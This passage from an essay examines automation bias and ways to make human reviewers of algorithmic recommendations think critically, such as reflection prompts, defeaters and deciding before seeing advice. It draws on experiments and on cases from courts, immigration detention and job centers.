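They accept that deferring to a system may be rational, and human intervention may even be undesirable, if the system reliably outperforms people at something people can't check. They object to deferring after weighing evidence that the advice is mistaken. The autonomy argument would apply even if the advice turned out to be right, because it concerns how the person reached her decision.

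But they don't apply it that way to the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment. They count the 38 cases in which an expert abandoned a correct estimate as strong automation bias, and the 29 in which the AI corrected a mistake as helpful consultations. The experts deferred to the same AI in both sets, without knowing which estimates were correct. If deferring damaged their autonomy in the 38 cases, it is hard to see why it didn't in the other 29.

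The autonomy argument is stronger when applied to values, where there is no correct answer to check afterward. If the housing officer believes that missed appointments are irrelevant but turns the family away because the software counted them, she has acted on a priority that isn't hers. The argument gives a reason to object to this divergence even if the family soon finds a better home elsewhere.

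Some people defer to software they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk assessments were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. American doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions, risk being labeled "overprescribers". Jovchevski and colleagues attribute such deference to institutions rather than to automation bias. They also don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. They argue that if the Israeli officers using Lavender had no time to verify targets, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, not from the officers' bias.

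### Making reviewers stop and think

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two kinds of "epistemic friction" to make reviewers think before they accept a recommendation. A reflection machine is software that questions the user about her decision. It might ask the housing officer why she is turning away a family in an overcrowded home. A defeater is information that undermines a reason for accepting the advice, such as a notice that the score does not count relatives who need care.

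Either could help someone who has forgotten a consideration or hasn't looked for it. A defeater seems less useful against strong automation bias, because the loan officer already knew about the gap in the software's data and deferred anyway. Neither would help much when a judge knows what she values but fears criticism in the press.

If a reflection machine asked for reasons only when the officer overruled the software, disagreeing would mean extra paperwork, which she could avoid by agreeing. The machine would have to question her just as often when she agreed. Whoever wrote the questions would also influence what she thought about. If they always asked about public safety and never about hardship, the questions could push her away from her values while making her feel thorough.

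### Tests on decisions that involve values

Researchers have tested review procedures mostly on questions with a right answer. Landes and colleagues' experiment on moral advice is an exception, although they did not design it to test a procedure. Participants gave their own rating before they read the model's advice, yet sensible advice still moved them toward the selfish option. Deciding first therefore did not remove the advice's influence, but the experiment can't show whether it reduced that influence, because no participants saw the advice before giving a first rating.

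Klingbeil and colleagues found a similar result in a game, as described by Jovchevski and colleagues. Players judged from a partner's past choices whether the partner would cooperate, and some then received advice to cooperate. Among players who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did after advice labeled as coming from AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The players had money or points at stake rather than another person's liberty, and some may have changed their estimate of the partner instead of their priorities.

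The legal right to disagree has been tested for much longer in courts and agencies, with very different results. Virginia's judges often rejected the form's advice, while ICE officers almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. The judges were independent, whereas supervisors could overrule the officers. Protection from such pressure, which none of the three rules provides, may matter more than formal authority. But sentencing and immigration detention differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

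Colorado's human reviews could provide better evidence if employers keep good records. Comparing each review with the original decision would show how often candidates did better when a person decided without AI. But the second reviewer may have different values from the first, and candidates who ask for a review are likely to have stronger cases than those who don't.

Requiring people to decide first would also create a record that ordinary review does not. When Polish clerks left nearly every profile unchanged, nobody could tell whether they agreed with the profiles or had never considered them. If clerks had written down a decision and a short reason before seeing each profile, the job center could have counted how often the profile changed their minds and asked them later which decision they stood by. Clerks might not welcome this record, because if they first chose to offer generous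 help and then followed the computer, a supervisor could see that they had disagreed with it. They might learn to write down whatever they expected the computer to recommend.
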